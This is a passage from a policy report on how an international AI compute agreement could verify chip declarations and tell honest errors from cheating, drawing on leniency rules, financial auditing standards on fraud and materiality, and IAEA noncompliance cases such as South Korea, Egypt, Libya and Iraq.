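A discount of 90 percent or more would create a different problem by giving operators less reason to keep good records. Suppose that an accurate chip inventory costs $100,000 a year and reduces the chance of a serious error from 40 to 10 percent, and that the operator would find and disclose any error. If the penalty for a disclosed error is $500,000, the inventory saves an average of $150,000 a year in penalties, which is more than it costs. If disclosure reduces the penalty to $50,000, the inventory saves only $15,000 a year, and the operator would spend less without it.

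In this example, the penalty for a disclosed error has to be above about $333,000 to make careful records worthwhile. But if the full penalty is $1 million and inspectors would find 10 percent of undisclosed errors, the penalty for a disclosed error has to be below $100,000 to make disclosure worthwhile. No discount can meet both conditions unless inspectors detect more than a third of undisclosed errors or the full penalty rises above $3.3 million.

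Another solution is to punish poor record-keeping separately. An operator could avoid a penalty for a disclosed error but still have to pay for an outside audit if it had no proper inventory. Leniency could also shrink each time the operator made the same kind of mistake.

If the discount for confessing were generous, an operator could deliberately run a prohibited training job, wait until inspectors seemed likely to find it, and then confess. It might willingly pay a smaller fine to keep a powerful model. The discount should therefore depend on giving up whatever the violation produced, including every copy of the model. Inspectors could confirm that the operator had handed over the chips, but they would have more trouble confirming that no copy of the model remained, since one might fit on a few storage drives.

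### Why states may stay silent

No court can fine a state the way OFAC can fine a company. A state's penalty might be sanctions, lost voting rights or, under the draft treaty, an attack on its data centers. Other governments would decide most of these after the violation was discovered, so a state could not calculate F in advance. Syria lost its vote at the OPCW and still did not make the declarations member states had demanded.

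The inspectorate can't guarantee D either. It can promise not to penalize a disclosed error, but a rival government could still use the admission to justify its own sanctions or to leave the agreement. Suppose a state would suffer 100 units of harm if it were caught, and 40 units from rivals if it confessed, even with no penalty from the inspectorate. Disclosure would then be the better choice only if the chance of detection was above 40 percent. States do sometimes admit to undeclared work, as South Korea did with its nuclear experiments, but a state with worse relations with its neighbors might expect more harm from an admission.

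Keeping disclosures confidential would reduce this risk, but the other parties rely on the inspectorate to tell them about violations. The inspectorate could publish only the total number of chips that parties had added to their registers, without naming them. If the agreement had just two parties with large numbers of chips, though, each would know that any large correction it hadn't made came from the other.

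A disclosure could also reveal military secrets, such as the location of an intelligence agency's data center. The state could avoid this by moving the undeclared chips to a declared site before reporting them. But inspectors would then lose most of the evidence of what the chips had been doing, so moving them would be reasonable only for small numbers of chips. For larger numbers, inspectors could visit the original site under managed access, as they sometimes do at nuclear sites.

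Deciding whether a state's disclosure was voluntary would also be difficult, because a rival could claim that its intelligence agency already knew about the chips. BIS's test would work better here than OFAC's, because the inspectorate can prove when it opened an inquiry. A government that wanted credit for what its intelligence agency had found could leave a sealed, dated notice with the inspectorate, which would open it only if the other state disclosed something.

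Part of the American system could apply without changes, since private companies own many of the chips. Each state could fine its own companies for false declarations, reduce the fines for those that disclose voluntarily, and pass the corrections to the inspectorate. This should help reveal honest errors and smuggling by employees, but it would do little if the government had told the company to hide the chips.

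### A correction window for first declarations

First declarations will probably contain more honest errors than later ones, because operators will be counting chips under unfamiliar rules. An agreement could therefore let parties correct their first declarations without penalty during a correction window, such as the 180 days after the draft treaty's deadline for first registers.

During the window, D would be close to zero, so even a small chance of detection would make disclosure worthwhile for a party that had made an honest mistake. After the window closed, parties could still disclose errors for an ordinary discount. Negotiators should rule out a second window from the start, since a party that expected one could delay disclosure until it opened.

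The amnesty should cover the failure to register chips, not how anyone used them. Otherwise a party could use undeclared chips for a prohibited training run and register them on the last day of the amnesty. A correction would have to include the chips' serial numbers, locations and acquisition dates, and the inspectorate would keep the original entry.

Adding chips to the register deserves more leniency than removing them. If an operator declared 4,900 chips and then reported finding 100 more, inspectors would gain 100 chips to monitor. If it declared 5,000 and then said it had only ever owned 4,900, it might have moved 100 chips elsewhere and be using the amnesty to erase them from the register. Inspectors should require evidence for reductions, such as the manufacturer's sales records.

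Inspectors could start visiting sites during the window, but a state that learned which sites they had checked could correct its declaration only for those. To prevent this, the inspectorate could withhold its results until the window closed and give no amnesty for omissions it had already recorded.

An omission left uncorrected after the window closed would be somewhat more suspicious. Suppose honest parties correct 90 percent of their omissions in time and parties hiding chips correct only 20 percent. An omission would then be eight times as likely to go uncorrected if the party was hiding chips. But if only 1 percent of the original omissions were deliberate, about 92 percent of those left uncorrected would still be honest mistakes.

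## Error, fraud and materiality in financial auditing

Financial auditors check a company's accounts much as inspectors would check a chip register, by comparing the records with what they can count or confirm. When the two differ, auditors have to consider whether someone made a mistake or lied. They have detailed rules for this, including rules on when a difference is too small to matter and when a small difference matters anyway.

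Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). ISA 240 covers fraud, ISA 320 covers how large an error must be to matter, and ISA 450 covers what to do with the errors auditors find. A revised ISA 240 applies to accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so for most companies it will first apply to the audit of their 2027 accounts. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes British versions, and its latest revision of *ISA (UK) 240* has the same start date. The United States has its own auditing standards, and its securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has published influential guidance on small errors.

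### How auditors treat intent

Auditors call a wrong or missing item in the accounts a misstatement. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a misstatement is an error if the action behind it was unintentional and may be fraud if it was intentional. Fraud also involves deceiving someone to gain an unjust or illegal advantage.

Auditors have to act when they identify or suspect fraud, but they don't decide whether anyone is legally guilty of it. They treat an allegation as suspected fraud as soon as they learn of it. They then question managers, usually at least one level above the people who seem to be involved, and assess any investigation the company has begun. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, they also consider whether to do more tests. If they find a misstatement due to fraud, they have to reconsider whether they can trust what the company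 told them earlier.

Auditors who can't establish whether fraud has seriously distorted the accounts may have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. An AI inspectorate could use a similar category to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion about a site, without accusing the operator of cheating.

Even clear evidence of intent may not show who is responsible. The IAASB distinguishes false reporting from theft of a company's assets, which thieves often hide with false records. It lists computer chips, diamonds and bearer bonds as assets that are easy to convert into cash. A false entry in a chip register could therefore mean that managers are hiding a cluster, or that a technician has been stealing and selling chips. In the second case, the entry is deliberate, but the state that submitted the declaration may not know about it.

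### Three thresholds

Auditors can't examine every transaction, so they decide in advance how large a misstatement would have to be to matter. This is materiality. According to the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), misstatements are material if, alone or together, they could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors use three amounts:

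- **Overall materiality** applies to the accounts as a whole. Auditors often start from a percentage, such as 5 percent of a manufacturer's profit before tax.
- **Performance materiality** is a lower amount that auditors use to plan their tests. It leaves room for errors they miss and for small errors that add up. Ciferi, a commercial auditing website, puts it at 50 to 75 percent of overall materiality in most audits.
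- **The clearly trivial threshold** is the amount below which auditors don't need to keep track of misstatements.

A misstatement can be immaterial without being "clearly trivial". Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), clearly trivial misstatements must be of a wholly smaller order of magnitude than material ones, or of a different nature, and must be inconsequential even when added together. Auditors who are unsure whether a misstatement is trivial must treat it as not trivial.

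An inspectorate deciding how many missing chips are material should start from the significant quantity, the number of chips that would make a violation possible, rather than from a percentage of the register. A prohibited training run needs the same number of chips regardless of how many a state owns, but a five percent threshold would rise with the size of the register, reaching 50,000 chips for a register of one million.

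### Six sites with missing chips

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 H100s, split evenly across ten sites, under an agreement that bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that limit would take about 3,200 chips 90 days. The inspectorate sets overall materiality at 3,000 chips, performance materiality at 2,000 and the trivial threshold at 100. Inspectors choose six sites at random and count every chip there.

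| Site | Declared | Counted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 9,590 | 410 |
| B | 10,000 | 9,620 | 380 |
| C | 10,000 | 9,710 | 290 |
| D | 10,000 | 9,550 | 450 |
| E | 10,000 | 9,650 | 350 |
| F | 10,000 | 9,680 | 320 |
| Total | 60,000 | 57,800 | 2,200 |

Each site is missing less than a quarter of performance materiality, so an inspector who judged each one separately might close all six cases. Auditors would add up the differences because each is above the trivial threshold. The total of 2,200 exceeds performance materiality and is only 800 below overall materiality.

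Auditors would also estimate the shortfall at the sites they had not visited. The six sites are missing about 3.7 percent of their chips. If the other four are missing the same share, that adds about 1,470 chips, for a total of about 3,670. Six sites are a small sample, but even if each of the other four were missing only 290 chips, the lowest number in the table, the total would be 3,360. The inspectors therefore have good reason to visit the remaining sites.

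The FRC lets auditors ask managers to examine a whole category of records, find the cause of an error and correct it. The auditors must then do further tests to see whether any misstatements remain. Inspectors could likewise ask the operator to recount all ten sites and then check part of the recount themselves.

Correcting the record resolves less in chip verification than in financial auditing. Once a company corrects an overstated profit, investors have the right figure, which is mostly what they need. If the operator changes its register from 100,000 chips to 97,800, the register matches the counts at the six sites, but 2,200 chips are still unaccounted for. Inspectors should therefore keep the case open until they know where those chips went or have good evidence that they never existed.

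All six differences are also in the same direction. If honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to make a register too high or too low, the chance that all six sites would be short would be 1 in 64. An operator removing chips would almost always produce this pattern, so observing it would multiply the odds of removal relative to honest error by about 64. Inspectors who had put the chance of removal at 1 percent would raise it to about 39 percent.

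But honest errors in a chip register probably aren't equally likely in both directions. Chips break and leave the building, and clerks forget to delete them from the register. If 80 percent of honest differences are shortages, six honest sites would all be short about 26 percent of the time. The same evidence would then raise a 1 percent suspicion to only about 4 percent. Inspectors need to know which direction honest errors usually take before they treat the direction of errors as a warning sign.

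The errors may also have a common cause. Perhaps all six sites use software that adds chips to the register when someone orders them. That would explain why the errors all run in the same direction, and inspectors could test it site by site. If it is true, the supplier's records should show 410 undelivered chips for site A and 290 for site C, and those chips should arrive later. An explanation that accounts for the total but not for the number at each site would be much weaker.

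Suppose inspectors then visit a seventh site and find 600 more chips than the operator declared. Subtracting these from the shortage would reduce it to 1,600, below performance materiality. Auditors may sometimes offset misstatements within the same account, but they must first consider the risk that other misstatements remain undetected. Chip inspectors can compare serial numbers to see whether the 600 are among the missing chips. If they are, the operator moved them without updating the register. If they aren't, they don't offset the shortage, and the operator has 2,200 missing chips and 600 undeclared ones.

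The trivial threshold is the weakest part of this example. Ten sites could each be missing 99 chips without anyone recording a difference, and the total would be 990, almost a third of overall materiality. With 250 sites, the total would be nearly 25,000. The threshold would have to be lower for operators with many sites, and chips may not need one at all, since recording a missing serial number takes little effort.

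### When a small misstatement matters

In 1998, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling and then called them immaterial. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes his objection that materiality is not "a bright line cutoff of three or five percent". The SEC's staff published guidance on the problem the following year.

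The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) considers a company whose errors inflate its net income by 4 percent, which a common rule of thumb treated as immaterial because it was under 5 percent. The staff accepted 5 percent as a starting point but found no basis in law or accounting literature for relying on it alone. The bulletin, which is the staff's interpretation and not a formal SEC rule, lists circumstances that can make a small misstatement material. Several of these have close parallels in chip declarations.

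| Circumstance in company accounts | Possible parallel for AI chips |
|---|---|
| The item can be measured precisely | Chips are missing from a count, as opposed to an estimate of utilization |
| The error turns a loss into a profit | An operator declares a cluster of 18 chips as 15, below the draft treaty's threshold |
| The error affects compliance with regulations | A training run's declared total is just below the limit |
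| The error concerns an especially important part of the business | The missing chips come from the cluster best suited to training |
| The error conceals an unlawful transaction | A false repair record hides a sale to a smuggler |

The SEC's staff treated intent as evidence that a misstatement is material, but did not think intent automatically makes it so. A manager who deliberately changes a figure presumably expects the change to matter to investors. Similarly, someone who forges repair records for 20 chips probably has a use for those chips. The IAASB ordinarily treats even a tiny fraud by senior managers as material, partly because it casts doubt on their honesty.

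Inspectors may need to know whether a small discrepancy was intentional to judge whether it matters, but they won't find out if they investigate only large ones. One solution is to fully investigate a few small discrepancies chosen at random. Auditors do something similar when they test items they did not consider material, to make their work less predictable.

In the United States, an intentional misstatement can be illegal even if it is immaterial, because companies with registered securities must keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail". To judge what is reasonable, the SEC's staff consider how significant the misstatement is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rule was. The last two factors would also be useful for judging misstatements about chips. An operator has a good excuse if it miscounted because the agreement never defined "chip",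 but not if it spent a year ignoring a serial number it knew was wrong and could have fixed in a minute.

Levitt's complaint is a reason to be careful about publishing thresholds. *The revised statement of auditor's responsibilities* (FRC, 2025) explains that British auditors' reports on accounts disclose the materiality the auditors used. If an inspectorate did the same and kept the figure unchanged, an operator would know roughly how many chips it could remove without crossing the threshold. But if the figure stayed secret, a state under suspicion could claim that inspectors had chosen it after the inspection. The inspectorate could record its thresholds with a neutral party before each inspection and vary them from year to year.

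### Signs that point to fraud

Auditors look for people with a motive to commit fraud, an opportunity to commit it and a way to justify it to themselves. They usually can't observe the justification, but they can often learn about the motive and opportunity before they find any misstatement. An operator that is short of compute and lets one employee both store the spare chips and edit the register would deserve more attention than other operators.

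The IAASB also lists dozens of circumstances that may indicate fraud, including missing documents, documents that appear altered, electronic files edited after they were supposedly final, and duplicated serial numbers. The last would be particularly useful for chips. If a manufacturer gives each chip a unique number, a duplicate must come from a recording error or a copied label, and inspectors can find out which by looking at both chips.

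Fraudulent accounting entries often appear at the end of a reporting period or after the books have closed. They may have little explanation, contain round numbers, or come from someone who doesn't normally make entries. A chip operator might write off exactly 300 chips the night before its declaration is due. Honest staff also catch up on paperwork before a deadline, so the timing alone is weak evidence of fraud. If a senior manager recorded the write-off and nobody can produce a repair record, an innocent explanation is much less likely.

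Managers can order employees to bypass the controls meant to prevent fraud. Auditors call this management override and have to treat it as a risk in every company, however honest the managers seem. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, for example, executives got compliance holds on shipments lifted. Inspectors of AI chips could ask for a list of every case in which someone overruled a compliance officer or switched off a log.

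Auditors must investigate inconsistent answers, including contradictions between managers. Syrian officials changed their explanations over several years, but inspectors could find some contradictions in an afternoon by questioning warehouse staff and managers separately. Minor differences are normal because people remember events differently, but a contradiction about whether a shipment ever arrived is more serious.

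The IAASB's examples don't include errors that all run in one direction, but auditors look for a similar pattern in managers' estimates by reviewing each year how earlier ones turned out. Suppose an operator has estimated for four years that its chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed, and later checks always give about 45 percent. Each estimate might be reasonable on its own, but together they suggest a bias that would understate the operator's computation every year. The bias could still be unintentional, and the IAASB acknowledges that auditors find it difficult to tell fraud from error in estimates.

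Auditors also presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue, unless they have good reason to think otherwise, because managers are often under pressure to report growth. An AI inspectorate could presume the same risk when operators claim that chips have failed or label workloads as inference. It would check these entries more closely, without presuming that any particular operator had lied.

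### How often audits detect fraud

Audits provide "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. The IAASB warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees. People who commit fraud try to hide it, and managers can falsify the records that auditors rely on. If several people cooperate, false evidence can look convincing.

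The standard gives no figure for how often audits succeed, and any such figure would be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 frauds are discovered, ten of them first by auditors. The auditors' detection rate seems to be 10 percent, but it is really 5 percent if another 100 frauds are never discovered. Neither figure includes frauds that people did not attempt because they expected an audit.

Audits miss fraud partly because auditors may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, and don't have to run tests designed to find forgeries. This keeps ordinary audits affordable, but chip inspectors would be too trusting if they followed the same rule, since smugglers have allegedly attached genuine serial-number stickers to replica servers.

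Auditors can check inventory more strictly when they think the risk of fraud is high. They can arrive unannounced, count every location on the same day, open boxes, and check that stacks of goods aren't hollow. They can also sort serial numbers by computer to find duplicates, or bring in an expert to examine specialized products. A convincing replica could pass all of these checks except the expert's examination.

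### What auditors have that inspectors may lack

A company generally has strong reasons to cooperate with its auditors. The law may require an audit, and lenders and investors may want one. If managers block access to records, the auditors can report them to the board, refuse to approve the accounts or resign, and any of these could harm the company. Inspectors may have less leverage over a state, which controls who enters its territory and may not care much whether they approve its declaration. A state that was cheating would welcome their resignation.

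Auditors can also usually report to someone with authority over the people they suspect. If they suspect a warehouse manager, they can go to the executives, and if they suspect the executives, they can go to the board. When inspectors suspect a government, there may be nobody inside the country who can overrule it, so they would have to go to the other parties to the agreement. This makes even a modest suspicion a diplomatic issue.

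Outside confirmation would also be less reliable for compute inspectors than for financial auditors. In one of the IAASB's examples, auditors write to a bank about a subsidiary's account and learn that the account doesn't exist. This works because the bank has no reason to lie for the company. A government could order domestic firms to back a false declaration, so inspectors would want confirmation from abroad, for instance from a chipmaker.

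An inspectorate could be more financially independent than an auditor. The company under audit normally pays the auditor's fee, so an auditor who accuses the company's managers of fraud may lose a client. An inspectorate could avoid that conflict if all the parties funded it by a fixed formula, although a large contributor could still withhold its share, as the OPCW's budget crisis showed.

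## When a discrepancy becomes noncompliance

A treaty's governing body has a harder decision than an auditor deciding whether to approve accounts, because a noncompliance finding (a formal decision that a party has broken its obligations) may lead other governments to impose sanctions or stop observing the treaty themselves. The general rules of international law that apply to this decision are broad, and a treaty can replace them with its own.

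### Breach, material breach and intent

*Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sets two conditions for holding a state responsible. The conduct must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. Omissions count, so failing to list a chip can be a breach, as can listing a false one. Other states don't have to show damage unless the obligation requires it.

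Whether a breach requires intent depends on the obligation, so the Commission set no general rule. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, but a state can breach some other obligations regardless of what its officials knew or wanted. If an agreement required each party to declare every AI chip on its territory, a party that overlooked 40 chips would probably be in breach, even if the mistake was honest. Its intent would matter mainly for how serious the breach was and how the other parties should respond. If the agreement prohibited only deliberately false declarations, inspectors would have to prove what officials knew before they could establish a breach.

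Knowledge can sometimes be inferred. In a 1949 case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because Albania knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and did not warn other states. A government could similarly find it hard to deny knowing about a data center that drew 50 megawatts from a state-owned grid.

Attributing a breach to the state could be complicated where private companies own the chips, because private actors such as smugglers do not normally act for the state. But the state submits the national declaration, so an error in it is arguably the state's own even if a company supplied the wrong figure. A state also cannot excuse a breach by citing its own law, so it would still break a duty to report clusters if its trade-secret rules kept a cloud company from reporting them.

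Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, only a material breach allows other parties to suspend or end a treaty. The text reprinted by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization defines a material breach as either an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its "object or purpose". The provision must therefore be important, but lawyers disagree about whether the violation must be too. Inspectors can check little without a declaration, so the duty to declare is arguably essential to a compute agreement. If it is, a literal reading of Article 60 could make the failure to declare a single chip a material breach. An influential 1987 American restatement of the law avoids this result by requiring the violation to be significant.

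The literal reading would be dangerous for an AI agreement. In some treaties, a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, and each of them may then suspend the treaty for itself. A compute agreement would probably be one of these, because a state has little reason to hold back if a rival does not. A government that wanted to stop complying could use a clerical error as its excuse. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breaches, and negotiators would be wise to do so.

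Diplomats also speak of "technical violations", a term with no agreed legal definition. They generally use it for a breach of procedure that they don't intend to punish, such as a late form, and a government can admit to one without admitting that it cheated. But anyone who calls a breach technical has already decided that it was harmless. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, uses the word differently. By "technical and legal" noncompliance, he means that the facts and the law establish a breach, whatever governments decide to do about it.

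### What the IAEA's Board has to find

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to remedy at once any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board does not have to make a finding whenever it receives a report, but Goldschmidt and others agree that it must tell the Security Council once it has found noncompliance.

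Noncompliance has no agreed definition. John Carlson, a fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, writes in *IAEA safeguards* (2022) that this is surprising, since the IAEA Board had already made findings of noncompliance against Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. He equates noncompliance with a material breach, because he thinks only a very serious violation would belong before the Security Council.

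The clearest case of noncompliance is diversion, when a state uses nuclear material for weapons. The governments that negotiated the model safeguards agreement doubted that inspectors could ever prove this, so they gave the IAEA's Board two other powers. Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand urgent action from a state, as it did when it called on North Korea to open two sites. Paragraph 19 lets it report a state if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so the Board doesn't need to show that any material went into a weapon.

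Paragraph 19 also protects the state. The Board must consider how much assurance inspections have already provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Carlson relies on an American history of the negotiations, which describes a concern to protect states from "trivial" issues unrelated to diversion. According to the same history, a state's failure to use its opportunity is a further ground for action.

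How much doubt is enough remains unclear. Inspectors can never completely rule out a secret diversion, so a literal reading of paragraph 19 would cover almost every state. Carlson thinks the Board needs sufficient suspicion, and that it should find that diversion happened only if this is more likely than not. Under that standard, a Board that put the chance of diversion at 30 percent could not find that the state had diverted material, but it might still find that it could not verify that there had been no diversion. Neither paragraph contains a figure, so the members would have to decide whether 30 percent was enough.

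### The burden of explanation

If a state fails to declare nuclear material, Carlson presumes that the omission may be part of a plan to divert it. The state then has to satisfy the IAEA that it wasn't. This is reasonable because the state has the records and can question the people involved, while inspectors may have only a sample or a photograph. The same reasoning would apply to an undeclared cluster, because its operator should know where it bought the chips and what they ran.

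The presumption is only a starting point, and the IAEA has to investigate any reasonable explanation seriously before it draws a negative conclusion. Carlson lists several innocent causes, including misunderstanding, poor training and a national regulator without enough independence. Inspectors should compare the undeclared material or activity with the state's plausible routes to a weapon. A few grams of material in a university laboratory might not fit any of these routes, but an undeclared enrichment plant would fit so well that Carlson expects the Board to conclude that diversion was the most likely explanation.

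For chips, the equivalent would be to list what a prohibited training run needs, such as enough chips, fast links between them, training data and a skilled team, and check how many of these the undeclared site had. Four hundred chips sold to a film studio for rendering, with no fast network, would be less worrying than the same number in one room with a team that trains language models.

A state can also be in noncompliance by refusing to cooperate. Carlson considers this a material breach in its own right if it prevents the IAEA from doing its work, so the Board wouldn't have to decide whether the state was hiding anything. He makes an exception for a state that has a good reason to keep inspectors out temporarily, such as a major safety problem, and tries in good faith to satisfy them some other way. A data center operator might have a similar reason after a fire, but it could still send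 inspectors the power records and let them watch the doors.

### South Korea, Egypt and Libya

Within about a year, the Board considered three states that had failed to declare nuclear work. It made a finding only against Libya.

In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The scientists made only about 200 milligrams, which averaged 10 percent uranium-235 and peaked at 77 percent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) also describes 154 kg of undeclared uranium metal from the 1980s and a 1982 experiment in separating plutonium from a small fuel assembly. The assembly contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than one ten-thousandth of a significant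 quantity. If a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs 3,200 chips, the same fraction would be less than a third of one chip.

The amounts were tiny, but South Korea had not been candid about them. In 1983 it had reported the dissolved fuel assembly as a discarded one that had never been in a reactor. IAEA samples taken at the site revealed traces of plutonium in 1997. The IAEA raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea admitted the experiment only in March 2004, after further samples and another request. It also refused visits to its laser center in 2002 and again in 2003. When it later let inspectors in, it didn't allow them to take environmental samples and maintained that the laser program had used no nuclear material.

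Under the standard BIS applies to companies, South Korea would probably have received credit for disclosing the laser enrichment, which the IAEA had asked about but apparently not discovered. It would have received no credit for disclosing the plutonium, because inspectors already had samples and had begun an inquiry.

After disclosing the enrichment, South Korea cooperated actively, giving inspectors access to scientists, sites and dismantled equipment and letting them take samples. Its government said it had not known about the experiments. According to South Korea, the institute's president alone had authorized the laser work, and some 14 scientists had taken part. The IAEA planned to look into this account further. If it was true, the scientists had concealed the work from their own government as well as from inspectors.

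The Board dealt with the case on November 26, 15 days after the Director General's report. It called the failure to report "of serious concern", but noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). It made no finding of noncompliance. Inspectors were still waiting for records of the plutonium experiment and had not yet explained why samples said to come from a Korean mine contained depleted uranium, which does not occur naturally.

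The report on Egypt followed in February 2005. Egypt had failed to declare imported uranium and thorium compounds, some fuel rods, several facilities, and experiments from 1990 to 2003 in which scientists irradiated uranium and thorium and then dissolved them. Egypt said it had been unclear about its duties, particularly for small amounts used in research, and scientists had published some of the work. The Arms Control Association reports no indication of a weapons program and says the findings up to then were consistent with Egypt's account. Again the Board made no finding of noncompliance.

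Later events partly supported the explanation that Egypt's regulator was weak. Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt* reports that Egypt told the IAEA in 2004 that the regulator lacked the means for "effective control" of all nuclear work. A presidential decree strengthened the regulator in 2006, and its staff then searched the country and found more undocumented items. A government trying to hide its nuclear work would have had little reason to order that search. But the new items and the traces of highly enriched uranium also meant the Board had known less in 2005 than it may have thought.

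Libya's case was much more serious. In December 2003, it announced it would give up its weapons of mass destruction programs. Annan (2004) passed on the Board's resolution in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*. The resolution records that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement over an extended period and acquired documents on designing and building nuclear weapons. The Board found noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while commending Libya for its cooperation.

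| | South Korea | Egypt | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared material | 154 kg of uranium metal, 0.7 g of plutonium, 0.2 g of enriched uranium | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds, fuel rods | No amounts in the Board's resolution |
| Purpose | Scientific interest, according to South Korea | Research, with no sign of a weapons program | Nuclear weapons, as Libya admitted |
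| Concealment | Refused visits, false report in 1983 | Undeclared, but partly published | Secret weapons program for many years |
| Cooperation | Active from August 2004 | Cooperated with the investigation | Unrestricted access from December 2003 |
| Outcome | "Serious concern", no finding | No finding | Noncompliance, reported for information only |

The Board's resolution on Libya does not mention any quantity of nuclear material. Purpose apparently mattered much more than scale. Libya's excellent cooperation did not prevent the finding of noncompliance, but it affected what happened next. In its *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004), the UN Security Council took note of the case that April but did not penalize Libya. Goldschmidt adds that the United States lifted some of its sanctions the same month, and that Libya held a seat on the Security Council less than four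 years later.

### Whether politics decided

Critics think that South Korea and Egypt escaped a finding because they had powerful friends. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) objects that South Korea went unpunished while the IAEA continued to investigate Iran, whose breaches the article considers no worse. It argues that South Korea had enriched uranium to a level that could only reflect an interest in weapons. The result was a good reason to ask hard questions, but it did not prove such an interest, because 77 percent was the peak in a tiny sample and scientists testing a new method might simply want to see how well it works.

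Goldschmidt's criticism is more persuasive, partly because he concedes much of the other side's case. He writes that politics played a dominant role in the decision on South Korea. Reporting South Korea to the Security Council would have been embarrassing because the Board had not yet found Iran in noncompliance for much more severe violations, and because South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear program. He thinks the Board probably also considered this recent precedent when it decided on Egypt. He rejects the argument that Egypt's quantities were too small to matter, pointing out that the quantities in Iran's undeclared experiments could also be called small, yet the Board had not treated those experiments as trivial.

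The reply is that the facts differed. Goldschmidt himself found no indication of military involvement in South Korea or Egypt, and no grounds to conclude that either country had a policy of concealment. Carlson attributes both cases to misunderstanding and weak oversight, which he lists as innocent causes. The IAEA later concluded that all nuclear material in South Korea had remained in peaceful use, so the Board's leniency did no obvious harm there.

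These differences explain quite well why the Board treated Libya more severely, but they don't fully explain why it made no finding against the others. Goldschmidt argues that failing to declare nuclear material over a long period is noncompliance, and that good behavior afterward can affect only the response. Carlson argues that an omission may not be noncompliance if it turns out to have nothing to do with diversion. Without an agreed definition, Board members could choose whichever view suited their relations with the state, and the other members could not show that the choice was wrong. Three cases are too few to tell how often this happened.

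Goldschmidt wanted the Board to treat any special report on a state as a finding of noncompliance unless it explicitly said otherwise. He also wanted the Board to find South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance retroactively and inform the Security Council without asking for penalties, as it had with Libya. One objection is that inspectors might avoid writing special reports and put serious breaches in the less detailed annual report instead. He considers this unlikely, because the IAEA would lose credibility if a breach it had played down turned out to be part of a secret program. But he may underestimate the temptation, because unlike Libya, which had already renounced its weapons when the Board made its finding, a state that insists it made an honest mistake could take the word "noncompliance" as a punishment and stop cooperating.

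### Iraq's missing weapons

A state can fail to explain a discrepancy even when it has nothing left to hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq hid some of them, then destroyed many without inspectors present and without adequate records. For years, inspectors could not reconcile the amounts Iraq had produced or imported with the amounts they could confirm it had destroyed.

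In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 offered Iraq a last chance to comply and required a new declaration. False statements or omissions in it, combined with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a further material breach. Iraq's declaration the next month left many old discrepancies unexplained. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, although other governments disputed that the resolution allowed force without another vote. Search teams later found some old chemical munitions, but not the stockpiles that the missing amounts had suggested. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

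Iraq had broken its obligations to declare its weapons and cooperate with inspectors, but this did not prove that it still had the weapons. A failure to explain a discrepancy helps establish a breach, but it is much less reliable as evidence of what exists now. Suppose an operator shredded 500 chips without a witness and later lost the paperwork. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the chips would still count as working because the inspectorate had not certified their destruction. A council could fairly find that the operator broke the certification rule. But before anyone imposed sanctions over a secret cluster, inspectors should look for signs that the 500 chips were running somewhere, such as unexplained electricity use or purchases of matching network equipment.

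Syria also had unexplained quantities, but it turned out to have hidden munitions. Inspectors therefore could not have determined from unexplained quantities alone which of the two governments still had weapons.

### Criteria for a compute agreement

Negotiators could give a body like the draft treaty's council some criteria by writing down the considerations that seem to have mattered in the nuclear cases. The table applies these considerations to AI chips, under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP.

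| Factor | Suggests an error | Suggests noncompliance |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 40 chips missing, where a prohibited run needs 3,200 | Enough chips or unexplained computation for a prohibited run |
| Purpose | Chips rendered films or ran weather models | Chips networked for training, with the data and staff to do it |
| Concealment | Bills and internal records list the chips | Forged labels, altered logs or a bypassed power meter |
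| Pattern | One mistake, or several in different directions | Repeated omissions that all favor the operator |
| Cooperation | Prompt access and relevant records | Access refused and no alternative offered |
| Repair | Chips registered, cause fixed, unapproved models surrendered | Register corrected, but the chips or models kept |

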